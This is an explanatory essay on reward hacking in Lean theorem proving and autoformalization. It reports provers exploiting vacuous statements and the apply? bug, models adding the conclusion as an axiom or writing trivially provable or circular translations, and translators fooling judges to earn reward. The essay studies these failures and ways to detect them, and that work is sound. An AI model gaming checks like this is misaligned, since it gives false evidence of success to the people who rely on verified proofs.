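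This argument works best for statements that still require some mathematics. A vacuous theorem mainly trains the prover to find contradictions, and a prover can add that search to any proof at little cost. For an inequality, it might write:

```lean
first
  | (exfalso; linarith)
  | nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Here `first` tries the upper alternative, a quick vacuity test by linear arithmetic. If that fails, it tries the lower one, an ordinary attempt at the inequality. On a faithful statement, the extra line adds a few tokens and a little computing time but doesn't affect the reward. Even if vacuous theorems are rare, little in training would remove the habit once the prover has it.

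Mathematicians also have good reason to check whether hypotheses are consistent. But a mathematician who finds a contradiction tells the author that the problem is wrong, while the prover submits the contradiction as a solution and gets full reward. A developer could separate these solutions from genuine ones by running a vacuity test on every statement that the prover solves.

Training on faithful statements can also teach shortcuts. One problem in Ji and colleagues' paper is to evaluate 11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1. A student is supposed to recognize the expansion of (11 − 1)⁵, which is 10⁵. But the Lean version includes the answer, 100,000, so a prover can get the reward by arithmetic and learns to calculate instead of recognizing the pattern.

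There is little evidence that provers learn to look for defects in statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", but their example is a bug in Lean rather than a defect in a statement. Before version 4.20.0, the library search command `apply?` could make a proof appear successful although no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one for a miniF2F problem and two for problems from another benchmark, PutnamBench.

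The case shows that a prover can be rewarded for a proof that proves nothing if the reward depends on whether Lean appears to accept it. It doesn't show that training made the prover more likely to use the bug, since `apply?` is a command that a model could try for ordinary reasons. Showing that would require comparing how often the prover used the bug before and after training. To test whether vacuous theorems affect a prover's habits, a developer could train one copy with them and another without, then measure how often each copy starts by looking for a contradiction.

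### How AlphaProof used imperfect translations

AlphaProof is the best-known example of training on translations that nobody checked one by one. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes how it learned from millions of automatically formalized problems. Its training resembles that of AlphaZero, the game-playing program, so the GRPO figures above don't apply directly. But AlphaProof also depends on successful attempts to learn from, and a false theorem provides none if only a proof counts as success.

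AlphaProof was rewarded for disproofs as well as proofs, so it could learn from false statements. In GRPO, rewarding disproofs is like adding the negation of each statement to the training set. But vacuous theorems and weakened versions of true claims are true, so they can't be disproved, and the prover can earn reward from them only by proving them.

AlphaProof continued to train while working on the hardest problems. It generated a very large number of variants of each target problem, including simpler ones, and practiced on those before returning to the original. These variants need not faithfully state any existing problem. A special case is deliberately weaker than the target and is useful because it is easier to prove. If a variant is trivial or false, the system wastes some computing time, but nobody will mistake its proof for a solution to the olympiad problem.

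Only the target statements had to be faithful, and people wrote those by hand for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This seems to be the main reason AlphaProof could tolerate so many imperfect translations. These errors would matter much more if the system had also translated the target problem and been rewarded for proving its own version.

### When the model also writes the statement

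When the statements are fixed, the prover can exploit only weaknesses that a translator has already introduced. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can introduce weaknesses itself, and a reward for accepted proofs then favors translations that are easy to prove.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an informal problem. Four begin with a faithful translation, and one of those ends in an accepted proof. The other four begin with a weakened translation, and all four end in accepted proofs. Five of the eight attempts get the reward, so each success has an advantage of √(3/5), or about 0.77, and each failure has an advantage of −√(5/3), or about −1.29.

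The advantages of the four weakened attempts sum to about 3.1, and those of the four faithful attempts sum to 0.77 − 3 · 1.29, or about −3.1. Training therefore makes faithful translations less likely on balance, even though the model proved one. This can happen whenever the model occasionally produces both kinds of translation, even if it never intends to cheat.

Kim and colleagues examined whether prompted models already behave this way without any training on such a reward. They use the term "formalization gaming" for translation errors that allow a proof that a faithful translation would not allow. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem, prove its negation, or report that it could do neither.

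Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when a model did all of this in a single pass. When the models were free to choose their answers, each reported uncertainty in roughly 27% to 43% of cases, and its definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues then told the models which answer to prove, asking for both "true" and "false" on every problem. If both proofs succeed, either the two translations differ or the premises are contradictory. On the larger set of 203 problems, both proofs succeeded for only 7 to 11, depending on the model and the instructions, and most of these cases came from contradictory premises in the dataset.

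Another version of the instructions hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. An automated judge examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass experiments. It attributed 17 of the 49 given with the hint to unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of the 75 given without it. These numbers are small, and the judge missed some errors, but they suggest that pressure to find a proof affects how faithful the translations are.

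Separating translation from proof produced more problems. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts, or about 12%. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. The circular theorem about arithmetic sequences had the same flaw, but here the extra assumption appeared during the proof. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms had taken more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), so the axioms may have been a response to failure.

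DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the statement at this stage. Its errors were in the original translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the premise and conclusion as different statements, failed to derive the conclusion, added it as an axiom, and then answered "uncertain".

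The expected answer was "true". A reward for correct answers, or for accepted proofs that leave the statement unchanged, would therefore have favored DeepSeek-R1's circular translation over GPT-5's faithful one. Developers can catch GPT-5's method by comparing the statement before and after the proof, as Lean's comparator does. They can't catch DeepSeek-R1's error this way, because it was in the statement from the start.

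### Training on the compiler's approval

In experiments that train translators, the model writes only the formal statement and puts `sorry` in place of a proof, so the reward depends only on the translation. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave an attempt a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the statement as well formed and a language model judged it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise.

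To see whether both checks were necessary, they also trained models with only one. The model rewarded only for passing Lean's check learned to write the same kind of simple statement for every problem. On ProofNet, Lean accepted 100% of its statements and the judge approved none. The model rewarded only for passing the judge's check learned to copy the English text into its answer. The judge approved about 75% of the results, but Lean accepted only 0.27%.

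For an exercise about functions of a complex variable, the model trained on Lean's approval alone wrote:

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

`False` is as strong as a statement can be, since it implies everything, and no prover could prove it. The reward never required a proof, so the model had no reason to prefer a weak statement, and `True` would have earned the same reward. If the reward had also required an accepted proof, only `True` or a similarly easy statement would have earned it. Whether the error makes a statement too strong or too weak thus depends on what the reward requires after the statement type-checks.

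In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 problems and two other models. They measured faithfulness with a language-model judge, whether or not its verdict was part of the reward.

| Model and reward | Accepted by Lean but judged unfaithful | Accepted by Lean and judged faithful |
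|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Lean's approval only | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both checks | 7.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Lean's approval only | 83.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, both checks | 3.7% | 23.2% |

When Gemma was trained on Lean's approval alone, the share of its statements that were well formed but unfaithful rose from 5.6% to 83.2%, while the share that were both well formed and faithful fell from 16.5% to 10.4%. A developer who looked only at whether Lean accepted the statements would have seen the success rate rise from about 22% to 94%. These figures are evidence that reinforcement learning itself can produce unfaithful output, and much better evidence than the `apply?` bug, because they compare the same model before and after training. But Gemma was trained as a translator, and a prover given fixed statements can't replace a hard problem with `True`.

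### How much a judge in the reward helps

Adding a judge to the reward helps. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports a similar benefit from giving a translator feedback from a consistency check as well as a syntax check. On ProverBench, the share of translations consistent with the original problem rose from 75.68% with only the syntax check to 89.78% with both.

But the judge's mistakes become part of the reward. Huang and colleagues tested their main judge, DeepSeek-V3, on correct translations from ProofNet and on versions that a language model had deliberately altered. It accepted 76.8% of the correct translations and 6.5% of the altered ones. If a model produces eight wrong but well-formed translations of a problem, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 41% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that translation gets an advantage of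 2.65.

These rates also give a rough estimate of how often each version would earn a reward that requires both the judge's approval and an accepted proof. Suppose the model can prove a weakened version of a problem 90% of the time. That version then earns the reward in 0.9 · 6.5%, or about 5.8%, of attempts. If the model can prove the faithful version 20% of the time, the faithful version earns the reward in about 15% of attempts, so training favors it. If the model can prove the faithful version only 2% of the time, the figure drops to 1.5%, and training favors the weakened version.

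The two are equal when the model proves the faithful version about 8% of the time. The break-even point rises to about 23% with Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker judge that Huang and colleagues tested, which accepted about 20% of the altered translations. A judge therefore protects easy problems much better than hard ones, and developers train provers largely to solve hard ones. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because the altered translations were not written by a model that had trained against the judge.

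Huang and colleagues looked for signs of such training effects by reviewing samples from their own translator and from an older one that had not trained against a judge. An automated judge approved 50.4% of their translator's well-formed statements, and people approved 38.8%. For the older translator, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The gap was about 12 percentage points for both translators, so training doesn't seem to have taught the model to fool the judge. The judge in this comparison was Qwen2.5-7B, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied the reward during most of the training, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that only DeepSeek-V3 misses.

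One of the statements that Huang and colleagues print as typical of training with both checks has a serious defect. The exercise is to prove that if a function *f* is holomorphic (differentiable as a function of a complex variable) on an open set, and its imaginary part is constant, then *f* is constant. The Lean version begins its hypothesis about *f* like this:

```lean
∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧ ...
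```

This assumes that every set of complex numbers is open. The set {0} isn't open, so the hypothesis is contradictory and the theorem is vacuous. The author presumably meant "if *U* is open, then", which needs an arrow instead of `∧`.

Replacing the symbol would make the theorem false. The hypothesis about the imaginary part requires only that *f*(*z*) and *f*(*w*) have the same imaginary part when they are equal, which is true of every function. The rest of the hypothesis requires *f* to have a constant slope, and *f*(*z*) = *z* has a constant slope but is not constant. A prover given the corrected version could therefore disprove it and expose the second error, whereas a prover given the printed version could earn its reward by applying the hypothesis to {0}.

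## How much does a machine-checked proof show about the intended claim?

An accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true, but it establishes the intended claim only if that statement is faithful or too strong. The prover's success is also evidence that the statement is too weak, because provers succeed more often on easy statements, and weakened statements are usually easier than faithful ones. Proved statements therefore tend to include a larger share of weakened ones than the original collection.

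### The effect of selection

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a proved statement is too weak rather than faithful are

(share too weak / share faithful) × (proof rate on weak statements / proof rate on faithful statements).

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the formal statements in a collection are faithful, 15% are too weak, and 15% are too strong and false. If a prover proves 20% of the faithful statements and 80% of the weak ones, the odds that a proved statement is too weak rather than faithful are (15/70) × (80/20), or about 0.86. So 46% of its proofs are of weak statements. The false statements don't affect this share because they can't be proved. The table applies several proof rates to 2,000 such statements, of which 1,400 are faithful and 300 are too weak.

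| Proof rate on faithful statements | Proof rate on weak statements | Faithful statements proved | Weak statements proved | Weak share of all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 14 | 240 | 94% |
| 20% | 80% | 280 | 240 | 46% |
| 90% | 95% | 1,260 | 285 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 300 | 18% |

Before the prover starts, a randomly chosen statement has a 70% chance of being faithful. If the prover can prove 90% of the faithful statements, an accepted proof raises that chance to 82%. If it can prove only 1% of them, as may happen with open problems, an accepted proof lowers the chance to about 6%. The harder the intended problem, the more strongly an easy proof suggests that the statement is unfaithful.

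This depends on the weakened statements being easier. If the prover proved 1% of each kind, only 18% of its proofs would be of weakened statements, the same as for a perfect prover. The weakened statements in real collections range from the one-line theorem about *a* + *a* to problems that still take substantial work to prove.

Accepting disproofs as solutions adds another source of error. Suppose the prover settles 1% of the faithful statements, proves 80% of the weak ones and disproves 80% of the false ones. It then reports 494 solutions, of which 480 (97%) leave the intended question open.

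### Correct answers to the wrong questions

Some of the best figures on open problems come from proofs in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's catalog listed as open in December 2025. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed, and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended.

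A proof checker would have helped with the 137 flawed answers, but it would have accepted the other 50 correct proofs as well as the 13. Proof rates like those in the table could produce this result. For example, if 15% of the 700 problems had an easier unintended reading, Aletheia would have settled about 48% of those (50 of 105) and 2% of the rest (13 of 595).

Feng and colleagues traced some of the 50 to errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Aletheia used the wrong one because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom began the list for his own use and thought perhaps nobody else would visit the site. Such a list can reasonably leave conventions to the reader. In Lean, whoever translates the problem has to choose a meaning before the prover starts, so 50 out of 63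 is not an estimate of how often Lean proofs miss the intended problem. But if some translations choose the wrong meaning, those that make the problem easier are more likely to be proved.

Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colors needed to give every vertex a different color from its neighbors. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The catalog asked whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though all its large finite subgraphs have large independent sets. Specifically, for every ε > 0, every subgraph with *n* vertices must have an independent set of more than *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> vertices once *n* is large enough.

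Aletheia correctly derived the answer "yes" from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another internal model attempted a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the *n* vertices. Its proof was also correct after the researchers repaired one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis. Outside experts then pointed out that the catalog's wording did not match the intended question, which also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Bloom's site had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it.

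The proof of the stronger version shows how much the omission matters. The graph's vertices are the pairs (*x*, *y*) of elements of an ordered set *D* with *x* < *y*, and an edge connects (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). Given any *n* vertices, we can find an independent set among them by assigning each element of *D* to group 1 or group 2 with a coin toss and keeping those whose first element is in group 1 and whose second is in group 2. No edge connects two of the kept pairs, because the shared element *y* would have to be in both groups. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so some assignment keeps at least *n*/4 of them.

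The proof uses a set *D* with more than ℵ₁ elements to make the chromatic number uncountable. The example fails if we keep only ℵ₁ of the vertices. Under the continuum hypothesis there are ℵ₁ infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so we can give each remaining element of *D* its own. We color each pair (*x*, *y*) by the first position where the sequences of *x* and *y* differ and the digit of *x* there. If (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *z*) had the same color, the sequences of *x* and *y* would have the same digit at a position where they differ. Countably many colors are therefore enough, so the chromatic number is no longer ℵ₁.

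The published question was too weak because it left out a condition on something that must exist. A reviewer who compared a Lean version with the catalog, or the catalog with the 1995 paper, would have found no discrepancy. The proof was also not as suspiciously simple as the one for Problem 124.

### What the AlphaProof Nexus reviewers accepted

After experts reviewed AlphaProof Nexus's results, Tsoukalas and colleagues counted nine solutions among the 353 Erdős statements and 44 among the 492 OEIS conjectures. The 44 includes only results that passed this review, so it doesn't show how many proofs the experts rejected after the proof checker had accepted them.

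Adamczewski and Bloom later re-examined the nine Erdős results. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and they consider four of those problems unambiguously resolved:

- Problems 125, 152 and 846 are resolved.
- In Problem 26, the system disproved a weaker claim than Erdős's. That is a stronger result, and it also refutes the original claim, for which a counterexample already existed.
- Problem 741 now counts as solved too, but one part is open if "density" means lower density.
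- Problem 12 has three parts, and the system settled two.
- In Problem 138, the system proved a variant that Erdős had also posed, while the main problem is still open.

A Lean statement that faithfully expresses a part or variant of a problem is not a misformalization. But a reader who sees only a problem number next to an accepted proof may think the proof settles more than it does.

In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message to a mailing list for OEIS contributors, Adamczewski (2026) reported that he had since run newer language models on the same 492 Lean statements. The best model proved or disproved 147 of them with a limit of $50 per attempt, and all his experiments together settled 160. At least 116 of those 160 were not among the 44 that had passed the manual review. He had not checked the translations himself and asked readers to do so before relying on a result.

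Within six hours, members of the list had found two bad disproofs. Antti Karttunen noticed that one had confused two sequences. D. S. McNeil found the other, which concerned the conjecture that a certain sequence is defined for every positive integer *n*. The Lean version also covered *n* = 0, and the disproof used only that case.

### Is a cheap proof a warning?

Adamczewski calls a very low cost a "red flag" when the conjecture seems difficult, and recommends skepticism about anything settled for less than $5. The two bad disproofs cost about a dollar or less. This advice applies the selection argument to individual results, since a cheap solution is more likely when the statement is wrong. But the threshold is his impression, and he has not measured how often it works.

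A faithful statement can also be cheap to prove. The second part of Problem 741, which dates from 1994, cost less than about $25 to prove with the different versions of AlphaProof Nexus, averaged over successful runs. Some old questions also have short proofs. One is the variant of Problem 138, in which Erdős asked in 1981 whether the gap *W*(*k* + 1) − *W*(*k*) grows without limit. The van der Waerden number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* for which every coloring of the numbers from 1 to *N* in red and blue contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one color.

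It does, because the gap is always at least *k*. The proof starts with a coloring of the numbers up to *W*(*k*) − 1 that has no *k* evenly spaced numbers of one color. It then adds *k* more numbers one at a time, coloring each red unless that would complete *k* + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case it is blue. This fails only if some number *m* would complete both a red progression with spacing *r* and a blue one with spacing *b*. Each progression must already contain one of the added numbers, so *r* and *b* are both less than *k*. Going back *b* steps from *m* along the red progression, or *r* steps along the blue one, leads to the same number, *m* − *rb*. That number would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

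A reader can check this proof in a few minutes and see that it answers the question. A short proof is therefore a reason to recheck the statement, but its length alone can't settle whether the statement is correct. A long or expensive proof doesn't guarantee a correct statement either. The stronger version of Problem 75 took a substantial argument and still missed the intended question.

Formal statements of hard problems need to be very accurate, because when a prover can solve few of the problems, a small share of weak statements can account for many of its proofs. On the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (about 3%) within the $300 limit, and four other models resolved none. If a prover proved 3% of the faithful statements in a collection and 80% of the weak ones, about one in five of its proofs would be of a weak statement, even if 99% of the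 collection were faithful and only 1% too weak.

Bloom's work gives good reasons to trust the two results more than this calculation suggests. He reviewed all 18 machine-translated statements, and where the existing collection had several versions of a problem, he chose the one that represented it best. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more conjectures, including Problem 1, which it disproved. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five solutions and recast the disproof of Problem 1 in terms of lattices. While doing this, he would very probably have noticed if a solution worked only because the formal statement lacked a condition.

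### Who should check the statement, and when?

When an AI generated a counterexample in 2026, Kevin Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalized it in Lean. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* he explains that he had stopped trusting many mathematicians on technical details nine years earlier. The Aletheia results give him good reason to ask, since more than two thirds of the graded answers were invalid. Feng and colleagues put more emphasis on a limit of formalization, which is that an expert still has to judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning.

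These positions are compatible. Using Lean to reject invalid proofs takes much less effort than having people do it, which leaves experts more time to examine what the statements mean. But Lean would not have shortened the most laborious step for Feng and colleagues, which was finding out whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

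Experts can check the statements before the prover starts or after it succeeds. In the illustrative collection with a 1% proof rate on faithful statements, checking everything in advance means reading 2,000 statements. Checking only the proved ones means reading 254, which include 240 of the 300 weakened statements, and each comes with a proof that may show where the weakness is. For AlphaProof Nexus, checking only the proved statements meant nine expert checks on the Erdős problems instead of 353. Checking in advance makes more sense for a small benchmark with expensive attempts, such as FrontierMath Erdős. It is also necessary if a score or training reward is assigned from the verdict before anyone reads the proof.

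Tsoukalas and colleagues regard their agents as powerful tools for detecting misformalizations. Such detection is useful for open conjectures, which have no known proof to test a translation against. *Formal Conjectures*, the collection that supplied the 353 Erdős statements, includes a note on the difficulty of formalizing statements without proofs and lists clarifying the precise meaning of conjectures among its aims. Boris Alexeev's work with Aristotle helped with that clarification by exposing the flaws in Problems 124 and 480.

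A proof that exploits an error in the formal statement can also be mistaken for a success. Harmonic's news page claimed that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems". The mathematician John Baez, correcting his own earlier post about AI solutions to Erdős problems, noted that Aristotle's proof for Problem 480 was trivial and exploited a formalization error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it exploitation when a prover finds a loophole in a statement, but the same behavior counts as detection once someone reads the proof and corrects the statement.

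How much checking a statement needs also depends on its subject. Adamczewski considers OEIS conjectures relatively safe because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations, whereas other statements rest on long chains of library definitions. That seems right for errors hidden in definitions, but elementary statements can still go wrong in how they treat 0, or because subtraction gives 0 where the answer should be negative. Another member of the list, M. F. Hasler, pointed out that "positive" is ambiguous, since the French word includes 0.

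### Do better provers help?

On a fixed collection of statements, a better prover produces a more reliable set of proofs. In the illustrative example, when the prover's proof rate on faithful statements rises from 20% to 90%, the share of its proofs that are of weakened statements falls from 46% to 18%, although their number rises from 240 to 285. Even a perfect prover would leave this share at about 18%, because 300 of the 1,700 true statements are too weak. Reducing it further requires correcting the statements.

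Once provers can solve most of a benchmark, researchers look for harder problems, where the proof rate on faithful statements is low again. Bloom selected the FrontierMath Erdős problems for their difficulty after AI systems had solved several well-known ones. At Astra's rate of about 3%, a collection with the illustrative mix of errors would yield 42 proofs of faithful statements and 240 proofs (85% of the total) of weakened ones.

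A stronger prover also disproves false statements sooner. This helps the collection's maintainer if they recheck doubtful statements that have been disproved. A benchmark that automatically accepts disproofs counts each one as another solved problem. Reported solutions to the 492 OEIS statements rose from 44 to 147, but the 147 have not had the same manual review as the 44, so some of the increase may come from errors in the statements.

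Better models could reduce these errors by translating more accurately. Adamczewski notes that an older and weaker AI system had translated the OEIS conjectures. Models can also help people read the results. In the *n* = 0 case, a language model received the finished disproof and the OEIS entry and wrote a summary in ordinary language. The summary pointed out that the conjecture concerned only positive integers, so the disproof didn't refute it. The conjecture still counted as disproved, and McNeil suggested a separate category for such cases.
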